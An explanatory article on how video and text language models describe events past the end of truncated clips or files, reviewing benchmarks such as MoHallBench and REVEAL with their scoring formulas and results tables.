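# How language models describe events that lie past the end of their video or text

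## What it means to go past the end of the evidence

A video language model takes in frames from a video and writes text about them, such as a caption or an answer to a question. When the video stops partway through a familiar event, these models often describe the rest of the event as if the video had shown it. Text-only language models do much the same with stories, transcripts and files that break off early.

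For *MoHallBench*, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for video models, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took recordings of dives, removed every frame from the water entry onward, and asked models to describe the sequence of actions in the remaining footage. One caption describes the platform, the jump and the flips, then ends with the diver "finally entering the water with minimal splash". Another caption for the same clip ends with the diver still flipping and twisting in mid-air. Chen and colleagues mark the first caption as wrong, even though the diver almost certainly reached the water. Across diving and ten other sports, the ten open models in the benchmark added an ending that the footage didn't show to between 6% and 67% of their descriptions.

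The evidence boundary is the point where the supplied video, audio or text stops. A truncated clip is a video with every frame after a chosen moment removed, so its boundary can come before the event is over. An unsupported ending is an outcome that a model presents as observed although the input does not show or contain it. It is one kind of hallucination, the field's broad word for output that the input contradicts or does not support. No frame of the diving clip contradicts a splash, so a checker who looks only for contradictions will find nothing wrong with the caption.

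*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, formally separates events from their recordings. It treats the world as a chain of states w(1), w(2), w(3) and so on, each of which shapes the next. A video is a series of frames x(1) to x(T). Each frame depends on the camera and the state of the world at that moment, and captures only part of that state. The evidence boundary is at T. The world still has a state at T+1, with the diver somewhere in it, but there is no frame x(T+1). The faulty caption presents the splash as something the video shows, when a sentence about the splash can only be about the state of the world.

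### Scripts

Anyone who has watched a few dives can fill in the missing second. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave the classic account of this kind of knowledge in *Remembering* (1932), where he called it a schema, "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". In *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, Brewer and Nakamura (1984) interpret him as saying that the mind forms a generic version of a thing from many instances and then uses it to take in whatever comes next. Bartlett also noticed a drawback in a task on memory for faces, where people's inferences "mingled unwittingly with the actual recall" of what they had seen.

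In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) introduced scripts to account for knowledge about everyday situations. A script is the usual order of steps in a familiar kind of event. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank gives the example of a restaurant visit, with scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Each action makes the next one possible, so the customer cannot eat until the food arrives. People learn scripts through repetition, and someone who has never been to a football game has no script for football.

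The evidence is that people largely agree on scripts, which would be of little use if everyone had a different one. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, had 33 Stanford students list what people generally do when they go to a restaurant. The lists contained 730 mentions of actions, and only four actions were mentioned by just one student.

Chen and colleagues break the dive into take-off, aerial manoeuvre and entry. This script is tighter than the restaurant script because a diver can't stop in mid-air, whereas a customer can leave before the food comes. The script prior is the expectation, learned from many examples, that the next step of a script will follow. In a language model, this expectation takes the form of probabilities over words, so we need not assume that the model stores a list of scenes like the ones Schank wrote down.

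Schank's group at Yale built a program called SAM that contained such a list, and its output already shows the problem on a small scale. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* includes a session about a short story in which John orders lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and goes. Asked what John ate, SAM answers "Lobster". Asked who brought it, SAM answers that the waiter did. The story does not include John eating or the waiter bringing the food. SAM hedges only when asked whether John enjoyed the lobster, answering "Probably".

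Few readers would object to SAM's inference that John ate the lobster. Storytellers leave out the obvious on purpose, and this story includes events on both sides of the meal, from the order before it to the tip and John's exit after it. The diving clip shows only what happened before the splash. If the story had stopped at "John ordered lobster", the claim that he ate it would have no more support than the claim that there was a splash.

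### Reporting, inferring and predicting

A person describing a clip can report, infer or predict, and philosophers call these speech acts. "The clip ends with the diver in mid-air" is a report of what the input shows. "The diver probably entered the water" is an inference, and the speaker uses "probably" to tell the listener that they have gone past the footage. A prediction given in answer to a question such as "What happens next?" needs no hedge to be honest, because the question already asks for something outside the clip.

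None of these is a fault, and a good assistant should be able to do all of them. *TempCloze* (2026) requires video models to fill a gap by identifying the missing middle of a video from its beginning and end. It excludes videos whose middle "could be almost anything", so the surrounding footage has to constrain the answer. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) sets the opposite task on edited videos, where the model must describe "what is actually observed rather than what should have happened". The fault under study here is presenting an inference as if it were a report of what the video or text contains.

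An inference about what happened after a video ends can be very likely true and still be wrong as a report of what the video shows. Suppose 100 recordings of dives are each cut just after the diver starts the run-up, and that 98 of the divers go on to reach the water while two stop at the edge of the platform. A model that writes "the diver enters the water" for every clip is right about what happened in 98 cases, but it misreports all 100 clips because each one ends before the splash. If the cut came in mid-air, when the diver can no longer turn back, the inference would be right nearly every time, but the clips still wouldn't show the splash.

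A tester who scored these captions against what really happened at the pool would give the model 98% and conclude that it sees very well. To find the fault, the tester has to score the captions against what the clip shows.

The 98% figure is too high for the caption in *MoHallBench*, which reported a *minimal* splash. The dive script includes an entry into the water but not the size of the splash. If half of the 98 entries were clean, a caption saying that the diver entered the water with minimal splash would be true 49 times in 100. A reader cannot tell from the caption that the flips came from the frames and the clean entry did not, because it describes both in the same sentence with the same confidence.

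Describing an unseen ending as if it happened seems fine in a casual summary. People do it too. A spectator who looked away at the last moment might say "she dived in", and correcting that would be pedantic. It is more of a problem when someone uses the text as evidence, for example to search an archive for completed dives or to find out whether a job on a server finished. Those readers need to know about the two cases in 100 where the expected ending didn't happen, and a model that always describes the expected ending will hide them.

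Ordinary words can also blur the line between report and inference. Both of the *MoHallBench* captions begin by saying the person "performs a dive", and a dive arguably includes getting wet. Chen and colleagues don't flag this wording. They flag captions that name the missing step outright and have a language model judge the rest. The judge counts an ending only if the text states or strongly entails that the missing action took place, and its instructions forbid it to assume completion from common knowledge. This rule is lenient, so the benchmark is more likely to miss a borderline ending than to count one that the caption doesn't contain.

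### From frames to words

Most video language models share a design that *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) describes as three connected parts: a visual encoder, a module that aligns its output with language, and a pretrained large language model. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) document an open model of this type in enough detail to trace how it processes a video.

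1. Software samples still frames from the video. *Molmo2* takes two per second, up to a normal maximum of 128.
2. A vision transformer, which is a neural network for images, divides each frame into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers.
3. A connector pools neighbouring patches and projects them into visual tokens. These have the same numerical format as the text tokens (words or pieces of words) that the language model reads.
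4. The language model takes in the visual tokens together with the user's prompt and computes a probability for every possible next text token. The program picks one, appends it and repeats the step, until the pick is the end token, a special token that stops the writing.

*Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2026) uses the standard term for the last step, autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole caption is a product of small steps:

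P(caption) = P(token 1 | video, prompt) × P(token 2 | video, prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | video, prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

Every factor after the first depends on both the video and the caption so far. The caption with the splash lists the jump, then the flips, and continues with "and finally". At that point, the words alone make "entering the water" a likely continuation. The formula doesn't specify how much the frames can lower that probability, so it has to be measured.

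A video language model usually receives all the sampled frames of a clip before it starts to answer. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which the frame tokens come first, then the text, then the answer. The model isn't describing the clip as it plays, so the end of the clip doesn't interrupt the answer. Nothing in this procedure ties the end token, which stops the answer, to the last frame.

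Some newer systems work on a live stream. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that encodes each new frame as it arrives and adds it to a memory, so the model can use that frame when generating the next word of its answer. The end of the evidence then moves forward while the model writes.

Models can also receive explicit information about time. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that treats each sampled frame as a separate image and puts a text timestamp before the frame's tokens. The model could work out from the last timestamp that its footage ends at, say, 7.5 seconds, but not whether the original recording continued.

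### How input gets cut short

The simplest reason a video stops before the event ends is clipping, which happens when an editor trims the video, a researcher cuts it at an annotated moment, or a phone runs out of storage. An eight-second clip of a ten-second dive has the same file format as a complete eight-second recording, so unless someone adds a note, the only sign of the cut is in the pictures.

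A model that samples frames sparsely can miss events even when the video file is complete. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* points out that if a system uses a fixed number of frames, the gap between neighbouring frames grows with the length of the video. *Molmo2* reaches its limit of 128 frames at 64 seconds and spreads them evenly over anything longer, so the frames of a ten-minute video are about 4.7 seconds apart. A fall from a ten-metre platform takes about a second and a half, so an entire dive can happen between two frames. Sparse sampling does not explain the *MoHallBench* result, though. Chen and colleagues took 32 frames from clips averaging about eight seconds, or roughly four frames per second, and the splash was missing because they had removed it.

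Frame sampling is especially likely to miss the end of a video. A program that takes one frame per second, starting at zero, takes its last frame of a 7.9-second clip at second 7, so it misses a splash at 7.4 seconds. Clark and colleagues avoid this by always including the final frame, because most video players leave it on the screen when playback stops and users may well ask about it.

Sampling can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the file contains the splash but the sampled frames do not, and the caption mentions it. A person who checks the caption against the file will find it correct, even though the model had no more evidence for the splash than a truncated clip would have given it.

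A model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, also limits how many video frames it can process, because every frame uses tokens. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test in which each question comes at a set moment in a video, gives models 128 frames spaced evenly over the video up to that moment. Its designers chose 128 because it was the largest number of frames that fit in the context window of every model they tested. Developers also set caps below what a model can handle. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* describes training on videos of up to 2,048 frames, but the released software defaults to one frame per second and a maximum of 256 frames, which covers four minutes and sixteen seconds.

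The same problem occurs in text when a model receives only part of a file. A tool that opens a long log may return only the first 200 lines, or an upload may break off in the middle of a transcript. Suppose the 200 lines record the start of a backup and then a series of copied files. The backup script prints a success message when it finishes, and the full log may well contain that message. If the tool does not indicate that the file continues, the model receives the same text as it would if the backup had crashed after line 200.

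## Clips cut before the outcome

A tester needs to know exactly what is missing from a clip to measure how often models fill in the ending. Sport is convenient because a long jump or a javelin throw goes through the same steps every time. Chen and colleagues used FineDiving and TAPOS, two sports datasets whose annotators had already marked where each step begins.

Chen and colleagues named a closing step for each of the 11 sports. Divers enter the water, long jumpers and triple jumpers land in sand, and high jumpers, pole vaulters, vaulters and tumblers land on a mat. In the four throws (javelin, discus, shot and hammer), the closing step is the athlete letting go. The researchers cut every clip at the start of the closing step, as in the diving clip, and also kept the full version, which shows the ending.

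They then asked two yes/no questions about both versions. The plain question is "Does the video show [action]?" and the reversed question is "Does the video show no one [action]?", where [action] is the closing step. The correct answers for a full dive are "yes" to the plain question and "no" to the reversed one, and the opposite for a cut dive. Asking both questions exposes models that answer "yes" whatever the video contains. The captioning task used only the cut clips, and its prompt contained no hint that anything was missing.

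### Scoring one dive

Negative-sample accuracy covers the cut clips alone:

Acc(NS) = ½ × (a(plain) + a(reversed))

Here a(plain) is the share of cut clips for which the model correctly answers "no" to the plain question, and a(reversed) is the share for which it correctly answers "yes" to the reversed one.

Pair accuracy brings in the full clips too:

Q-PairAcc = (1/N) × Σ I[both answers in pair i are correct]

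N is the number of pairs, and I equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. A pair is the same question put to the full clip and to its cut twin, and the published scores average over the two wordings. (The definition in the paper could also mean the two wordings put to one clip. The raw answers rule that out: the best model would then score about 10% on cut clips and 97% on full ones, and its published score is 29.1%.)

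Suppose a model gives these four answers about a dive:

| Clip | Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Does the video show entering the water? | Yes | Yes |
| Cut | Does the video show entering the water? | No | No |
| Full | Does the video show no one entering the water? | No | No |
| Cut | Does the video show no one entering the water? | Yes | No |

Its negative-sample accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0), or 50%. The plain pair is right and the reversed pair is wrong, so its pair accuracy is also 50%. The model's answers about the cut clip contradict each other, since it rejects both the statement that the video shows an entry and the statement that it shows no one entering. Chen and colleagues also have a stricter score that requires all four answers to be right, and this model gets zero on it.

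### Results for the ten models

All ten models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives percentages, ordered by pair accuracy.

| Model | Correct on full clips | Correct on cut clips | Pair accuracy | Captions with the missing ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier2-7B | 98.4 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 5.7 |
| Perception-LM-8B | 83.4 | 37.4 | 22.3 | 53.7 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 95.7 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 52.4 |
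| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.7 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 57.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 98.0 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.3 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.1 | 42.3 | 7.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 99.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 36.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 56.9 | 48.7 | 6.8 | 54.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 99.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 66.2 |

Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. Nine of the ten models do worse, which is possible only because their mistakes are mostly in one direction. The same bias makes the high scores on full clips less impressive than they look. InternVL3 affirms the ending almost every time, so it would score about 99.8% on full clips even if it never recognised a landing.

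The benchmark's five other tests cover actions that models wrongly infer from objects, scenes, neighbouring actions or similar-looking movements. The best pair accuracy on those tests ranges from 34.8% to 63.1%, so the test on missing endings is the hardest of the six.

Some of the errors could come from badly placed cuts that left a frame or two of the splash in the clip. *EgoIntent* (2026) gives some idea of how often cuts are misplaced. It also cuts clips before the outcome, though it explicitly asks models to infer what the person intends and will do next. Its human checkers approved the cut in 603 of 640 samples. A similar error rate would affect about 6% of the sports clips, whereas the models get between 51% and 94% of their answers on cut clips wrong.

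### Why Tarsier2 writes better captions than answers

Tarsier2 included the missing ending in only 5.7% of its captions. But when Chen and colleagues asked it the plain question about cut clips, it answered 52.3% of the time that the video showed the ending. It got the reversed question wrong 87.6% of the time.

Its training may explain the good captions. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Tarsier2* that they started from the weights of Qwen2-VL, which has the worst caption score in the table, and trained it further on 40 million video-text pairs. They then fine-tuned it on 150,000 clips with descriptions that tie each event to numbered frames. One description, for example, matches frames 14 to 16 with a close-up of a hand turning the dial of a padlock. Such a description can't include an event that has no frames, so the model gets a lot of practice at describing only what the frames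 contain.

Another round of fine-tuning made the descriptions read more naturally. The last stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. Yuan and colleagues paired a favoured description of the intact video with a rejected description of a damaged copy, in which they had swapped two segments, reversed one segment, cropped the video to half its length or dropped half the frames. Descriptions of cropped videos tend to leave events out, so this stage pushed the model towards fuller descriptions and probably did little to teach it to stop early.

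The evidence that the frame numbers help is suggestive at best. When Yuan and colleagues left them out of the training, the score on a separate hallucination test fell modestly, from 71.9 to 68.6. They did not test that version on clips cut before the outcome. It seems unlikely that Tarsier2 makes fewer mistakes just because its captions are short, since it was the first model to cover more than 40% of the events in the reference texts on *DREAM-1K*, a test of detailed description.

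The yes/no answers may reflect how the model was trained. Both rounds of fine-tuning and the preference stage used descriptions, and none of them rewarded the model for answering "no" to a question about a missing event. The wording of the question could also be the cause, because it puts "entering the water" into the prompt, whereas in a caption the model has to produce those words itself. It would take an experiment to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a model's caption score isn't a reliable guide to how well it answers questions. LLaVA-Video also shows this, to a lesser degree, with the second-best caption score and the third-worst pair accuracy.

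### Moving the cut through a dive

Chen and colleagues also cut videos of dives at different points and asked Qwen3-VL both questions. The correct answers are the same for every clip because each one ends before the diver reaches the water.

| Share of the dive shown | Plain question correct | Reversed question correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.7% | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 45.0% | 63.3% | 54.2% |
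| 30% | 13.9% | 41.4% | 27.6% |
| 40% | 3.1% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes early. The first three rows cover the phase the annotators call take-off, and by the third, Qwen3-VL is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Between 50% and 70% of the way through the dive, the diver is mostly in the air, and the model almost never answers correctly, although the splash is still some way off. Misplaced cuts can't explain this pattern, because a clip that ends 40% of the way through a dive contains no stray frames of the water entry.

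Chen and colleagues conclude that the model takes a shortcut from the trigger to the outcome without checking whether the outcome is visible. The results would be much the same if the model had instead taken the question to be whether the diver entered the water. The further a dive has gone, the more safely a model can predict a splash, so it could get better at predicting the event while getting worse at reporting what the clip shows. Dives can't separate the two explanations, because the diver almost always enters the water.

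More frames from the same clip may not help either. Chen and colleagues varied the number of frames in another test, where the question names a common action with a visible object and the action doesn't occur. As Qwen3-VL went from 2 frames to 128, its accuracy on actions that did occur rose from 31.9% to 76.4%, but its accuracy on absent actions fell from 73.8% to 43.9%. These clips were not cut before an outcome, but as with the dives, the model more often affirmed things that weren't there when it had more to look at.

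### Do the models just say yes?

Two of the models usually answered "yes" to questions about cut clips, whichever way the question was worded. MiniCPM-V 4.5 answered "yes" to the plain question 99.4% of the time and to the reversed question 96.8% of the time, so it affirmed both that the video showed the ending and that it showed no one reaching it. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 100% and 84.5%. These two models have the highest accuracy on cut clips in the results table only because "yes" is the correct answer to the reversed question. Their low pair accuracy reveals this pattern, and their yes/no answers are little evidence of what they took from the video.

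InternVL3, by contrast, answered "yes" to the plain question for 99.2% of cut clips and "no" to the reversed question for 89.6% of them. Both answers affirm the ending, whereas a habit of saying yes would produce only the first. Six other models also answered "no" to the reversed question for about three quarters or more of the cut clips.

The reversed question is awkwardly worded, though, and a "no" could mean "no, no one does". Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to it for every clip, full or cut, so its answer seems to depend more on the wording than on the athlete.

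Moving the cut gives better evidence, because a model with a fixed habit of answering yes or no would give the same answer at every cut. Qwen3-VL answered "no" to the plain question for 80.7% of the dives when it saw the first tenth, and for 0.1% when it saw half. The captions don't depend on a yes/no habit, and seven of the ten models still added the ending to more than half of their captions.

### Leaving out the action before or after

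Life at home is less predictable than diving, so it can help with the question that the dives left open. Chen and colleagues took videos from Charades, a collection of everyday household activities, and counted how often each of 151 actions comes directly before or after another. The probability of the next action is

P(next | current) = N(current, next) / Σ N(current, a′)

where N counts ordered pairs of actions and the sum runs over every action a′ that follows the current one. A matching formula gives the probability of the previous action. They then trimmed videos to remove a likely neighbour and asked whether the video showed it. These are some of the stronger links:

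| Action | Neighbour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a book | Closing it afterwards | 93.3% |
| Taking a phone from somewhere | Putting it somewhere afterwards | 90.0% |
| Putting a dish somewhere | Taking it from somewhere beforehand | 87.5% |
| Opening a refrigerator | Closing it afterwards | 77.8% |
| Closing a door | Opening it beforehand | 59.1% |
| Taking a cup from somewhere | Drinking from it afterwards | 40.5% |

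Some of these percentages are based on very few cases. The figure for books is 14 out of 15, and for refrigerators it is 7 out of 9.

Across the ten models, accuracy on the trimmed clips ranged from 20.7% to 41.9%, and pair accuracy from 14.3% to 34.8%. Chen and colleagues also sorted Qwen3-VL's answers by the strength of the link, for probabilities between about 2% and 34%. Accuracy was 40.8% in the weakest quarter of that range, 22.4% and 23.0% in the middle two, and 18.4% in the strongest. The expectation seems to matter, although accuracy falls unevenly as the link gets stronger.

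Even the strongest links in this analysis are far from certain. A model that guessed based on what usually happens would not predict an action that follows a third of the time. Qwen3-VL affirmed such actions in 71.3% of its answers to the plain question. This is only limited evidence against the idea that it is sensibly answering a question about the world, because the missing action did take place in the original recording and the remaining frames may contain hints of it, such as a hand already moving towards the refrigerator door.

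The model could usually identify the action on screen. In a multiple-choice version, Chen and colleagues offered it the action in the clip, the missing neighbour, another action and "None of these". Qwen3-VL picked the action in the clip 70.0% of the time and the missing neighbour 18.0%. It is much better at choosing the visible action from a list than at rejecting an absent one on its own.

### Unfinished actions in MHBench

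*MHBench* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tests incomplete actions without relying on a predictable sport. It contains 1,200 videos of 20 simple actions, such as rolling up a sheet of paper. Each action comes in three versions. The original shows the whole action, the antonym shows its opposite (unrolling the paper), and the incomplete version shows the same objects without the finished action.

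"Incomplete" covers two kinds of video. In some, a person starts an action but doesn't finish it, for instance by only putting a hand on the paper. Others are still frames of the paper lying on a table. If a model describes rolling in the second kind, its description is a guess based on the objects, because no action has begun. Clips cut in mid-dive, by contrast, show plenty of movement and lack only its end.

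Kong and colleagues tested 11 open 7-billion-parameter models. Their pair accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 33.5%, and only three beat the 25% expected from random answers. Some leaned heavily towards "yes". LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO leaned towards "no", getting 81.5% right when the answer was "no" but 13.2% when it was "yes". The main results pool the three versions, so we can't tell from them how often a model treated an unfinished action as finished. In a smaller trial with 100 actions, each shown normally, in reverse and as a frozen frame, no model answered correctly for all three versions of any action.

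The same paper proposes a remedy, Motion Contrastive Decoding. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing the model's scores on the real input with its scores on a degraded copy. Kong and colleagues use the video played backwards as the comparison:

adjusted score = (1 + α/2) × score(video) − (α/2) × score(reversed video)

With α = 20, the forward score is multiplied by 11 and the reversed score by −10, so words that fit the video equally well in both directions gain little. The method raised VideoChat2-Mistral's pair accuracy from 19.4% to 36.3%, while the related VideoChat2's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 29.2%.

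The formula could well backfire on a dive cut in mid-air. The clip shows a diver falling towards the water when played forwards and flying up to the platform when played backwards. "Entering the water" should therefore score higher on the forward version, and the formula would widen that gap. Kong and colleagues did not test this case.

### What a person would say

Loose speech like the spectator's "she dived in" is normal, and marking a model down for it would be unfair. The captioning task mostly avoids doing so, because its judge accepts "performs a dive". Sethuraman and colleagues remove an action from a clip and ask for a one-sentence description. They are stricter and count any inferred cause, intention or outcome.

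The objection is stronger for throws. A javelin throw ends with letting go of the javelin, and it is hard to say that someone "throws the javelin" without implying that they let go. A caption for a clip that stops during the wind-up could therefore fail only because it uses the ordinary verb. The verbs "jump" and "dive" imply less about how the action ends. Separate caption results for each sport would help, but Chen and colleagues report them together.

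They also don't report how people do on the same clips. Some people would surely answer "yes" to "Does the video show entering the water?" after watching nine tenths of a dive. With a human score, we could tell how much of the models' error comes from loose but normal use of language. The closest comparison is in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports 80% accuracy for people and 58% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test that removes a moment from the middle of a video.

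Still, conversational habit is a poor explanation for invented details such as the "minimal splash". It also doesn't fit the early cuts. Shown only the first 30% of the dive, Qwen3-VL affirmed the water entry 86.1% of the time, but few people would say a diver had entered the water after seeing only the take-off.

### Larger and newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the latest frontier models on clips of familiar events that end just before the outcome. The ten models above are small, so their scores are not a measure of the best systems. Two related benchmarks give some idea of what to expect.

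*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) comes closest in design. It includes 500 pairs of simulated physics videos of scenes such as tumbling dice or balls dropping through pegs. One video in each pair shows the result and the other stops before it. Tiny differences at the start change the result, so a viewer of the shorter video can't work it out and should decline to answer. GPT-5 Pro declined in 0.4% of these cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.5%.

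Unlike a dive, a falling ball follows no script that would let a model predict which slot it will land in. Models evidently describe events past the end of the footage even when they have no strong expectation about the outcome, so the script prior can't be the full explanation. The answers might simply have been guesses. Pramono and colleagues checked around 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, drawn from the whole benchmark, and found that 87% to 99% of them described things that the video did not contain. When they told the models to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 Pro's rate of declining rose from 18% to 64% across the benchmark.

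In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They asked about things that a video leaves out because they are hidden, too small to make out, or happen before or after the recording, rather than cutting clips before an outcome. For some of these questions, the video contains no relevant evidence. Asked for a brief answer, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash 39.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the ten models in the sports test, declined 10.6%. The 32-billion-parameter version declined 23.4% and the 2-billion version 6.1%, so size seems to help.

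For other questions, the answer is out of view but visible clues make it likely, which is closer to the case of a diver in mid-air. GPT-6.1 Terra gave the answer that the clues supported 85.5% of the time, but worded it as a guess only 3.3% of the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 81.8% and 2.1%. The request for a brief answer may have discouraged words like "probably". When Zhang and colleagues told the models they could answer, guess or decline, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a correct and properly hedged guess for 49.8% of these questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 24.3%.

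## Videos with a step removed, inserted or reordered

When a model reports a splash in a dive video that was cut before the splash, it may have taken the question to be about the whole dive instead of the clip. Other edits can rule out this explanation. Suppose a cooking video is edited to show the serving first and the chopping last. If a model is asked for the last action in the video, the correct answer is "chopping". A model that relies on the usual order of cooking steps instead of the frames will answer "serving".

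These edits also change the kind of error a model can make, because the frames of the rearranged cooking video contradict the usual order. If a model gives the usual order anyway, its script prior has outweighed the footage, which is stronger evidence of a prior than a guess about something the frames leave open.

### A step missing from the middle

Sethuraman and colleagues ran several tests of this kind for their benchmark, REVEAL. In one, they removed a segment from each of 100 videos from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings of daily life. They describe the removed segment as an intermediate action in a sequence A, B, C, D, so the video continues after the gap. The models had to pick the right sequence of actions from a list. They were also told to write a one-sentence summary that included only what was visible.

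| | Summaries without additions | Multiple choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18% | 32% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 17% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 15% | 28% |

With 100 videos, a score of 38% has a margin of error of nine or ten points either way. The 40-point gap between Gemini and people on summaries is far too large to be chance, but the six-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5-nano could be. The bottom three models may have failed to recognise the actions, so their scores may not be good evidence about scripts. If the list had four options, as in the benchmark's other multiple-choice tests, guessing would score 25%, and these models did little better than that.

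The judge, GPT-4o-mini, failed a summary for any extra detail, so some of the 62% of Gemini's summaries that failed may not have described the missing step. Summaries of the uncut videos would show how many of the extra details are unrelated to the missing step. People's summaries failed 22% of the time, which Sethuraman and colleagues attribute to annotators describing actions they expected but hadn't seen.

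A missing middle step also differs from a missing ending because later footage can show that the step happened. Suppose someone picks up an onion, chops it and tips the pieces into a pan, and an editor removes the chopping. The onion is in pieces when it reaches the pan, so a viewer can tell that someone cut it. The story about John's lobster similarly includes events before and after the meal. When a video of a dive stops before the splash, no later footage can confirm or rule out the splash.

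Software that checks whether a person has followed instructions has to deal with this difference. The system in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) works out the skipped steps by subtraction:

skipped steps = all required steps − steps detected in the video

It finalises its list of missing steps only when the video ends, because a step that is missing halfway through may still come later. This rule assumes that the video and the procedure end together. If the clip were cut off before the diver reached the water, it would report that the diver had skipped the water entry, which is the opposite mistake to the caption with the splash.

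A step can also be missing because the person being filmed skipped it. *ESTANet* (2026), a paper on detecting such mistakes, includes an example in which the part of the system that looks at a long stretch of video labels a skipped step as if it had taken place. Another part, which looks at a short stretch, mostly labels what is on screen. Because the person never did the step, the first part's label is wrong about what happened as well as about what the video shows. This is only one example, but the system recognises actions and is not a language model, which suggests that a script prior can form without any text.

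### Videos played backwards

A video of a burning candle shows the candle growing when played in reverse. Sethuraman and colleagues give an example of a model that described such a video as an ordinary candle melting. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano reported nothing odd in a reversed video of water being poured.

To measure this more widely, they edited everyday videos. Some edits disturbed time by reversing the video, shuffling the frames within five seconds, cutting out eight to ten seconds, or mixing in scenes from another video. Others disturbed the picture with a colour tint, visual noise or a pasted-in object such as a car. Each model described the video, then said whether anything was anomalous, and then answered a more pointed question. For most of the time edits, that question named reverse motion, shuffled frames and abrupt cuts as things to look for. Even a partial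 mention of the edit in any of the three answers counted as a success.

Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of the visual edits but 30.6% of the temporal edits. Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected 56.2% and 2.8%, respectively. People detected 93% of the visual edits and 97% of the temporal edits.

Loose wording doesn't explain this failure well, because the model misses the edit even when a pointed question gives it the chance to mention it. These systems also have some information about the direction of playback, since Sethuraman and colleagues could recover it fairly often from the visual encoder of a smaller Qwen model. Still, a model that misses an edit doesn't necessarily describe the usual event in its place. It could miss an eight-second cut and describe the rest of the video accurately.

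People are also biased towards judging that a video is playing forwards. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) draws on an experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips, once forwards and once backwards. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones. Some movements, such as a hand going back and forth, look much the same either way, which probably partly explains the difference from the 97% in REVEAL. A model's mistake about a reversed video is informative only when the direction is obvious, as with the candle.

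Even then, some of the doubt about the dives remains, because the candle really did melt in front of the camera. A model could have detected that the footage was reversed and described the original event. A good description would then mention the reversal, but if the model writes only "the candle melts", we can't tell whether it detected the reversal.

### Steps in the wrong order

Questions about order make it clearer that the model should describe the video. Sethuraman and colleagues cut cooking videos into steps, shuffled them and asked for the first action, the last action and the full order. In one example, the original order is to cut vegetables, boil water, add seasoning and serve. The shuffled video shows serving first and boiling water last. Each question had four options: the answer that matched the shuffled video, the answer that matched the original, and two others.

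People answered 94.9% of these questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1%. GPT-5-nano got 24.5%, about what guessing would give, and the four open models scored between 13.6% and 20.4%. To do worse than guessing, a model has to be drawn to particular wrong answers. A second measure identifies which ones:

script share of errors = wrong answers that match the usual procedure ÷ all wrong answers

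If a model picked among the three wrong options at random, about 33% of its errors would follow the usual procedure. The actual share was between about 55% and 70% for the models and 2.6% for people, including errors on blank videos and on videos unrelated to the question. The human figure rests on few errors, because people rarely got these questions wrong. About two thirds of Gemini's errors followed the usual procedure, but it answered most questions about the shuffled videos correctly, so the share doesn't measure how often a model fails.

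The blank videos are entirely black, so the correct choice among the four options is "None of the above / Cannot determine from the video". People chose it every time. Gemini chose it for 9.3% of the questions when the video lasted 10 seconds and 1.0% when it lasted 45 seconds. The open models chose it 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-5-nano about 56%. When the models were wrong, they picked the usual answer 69% to 74% of the time.

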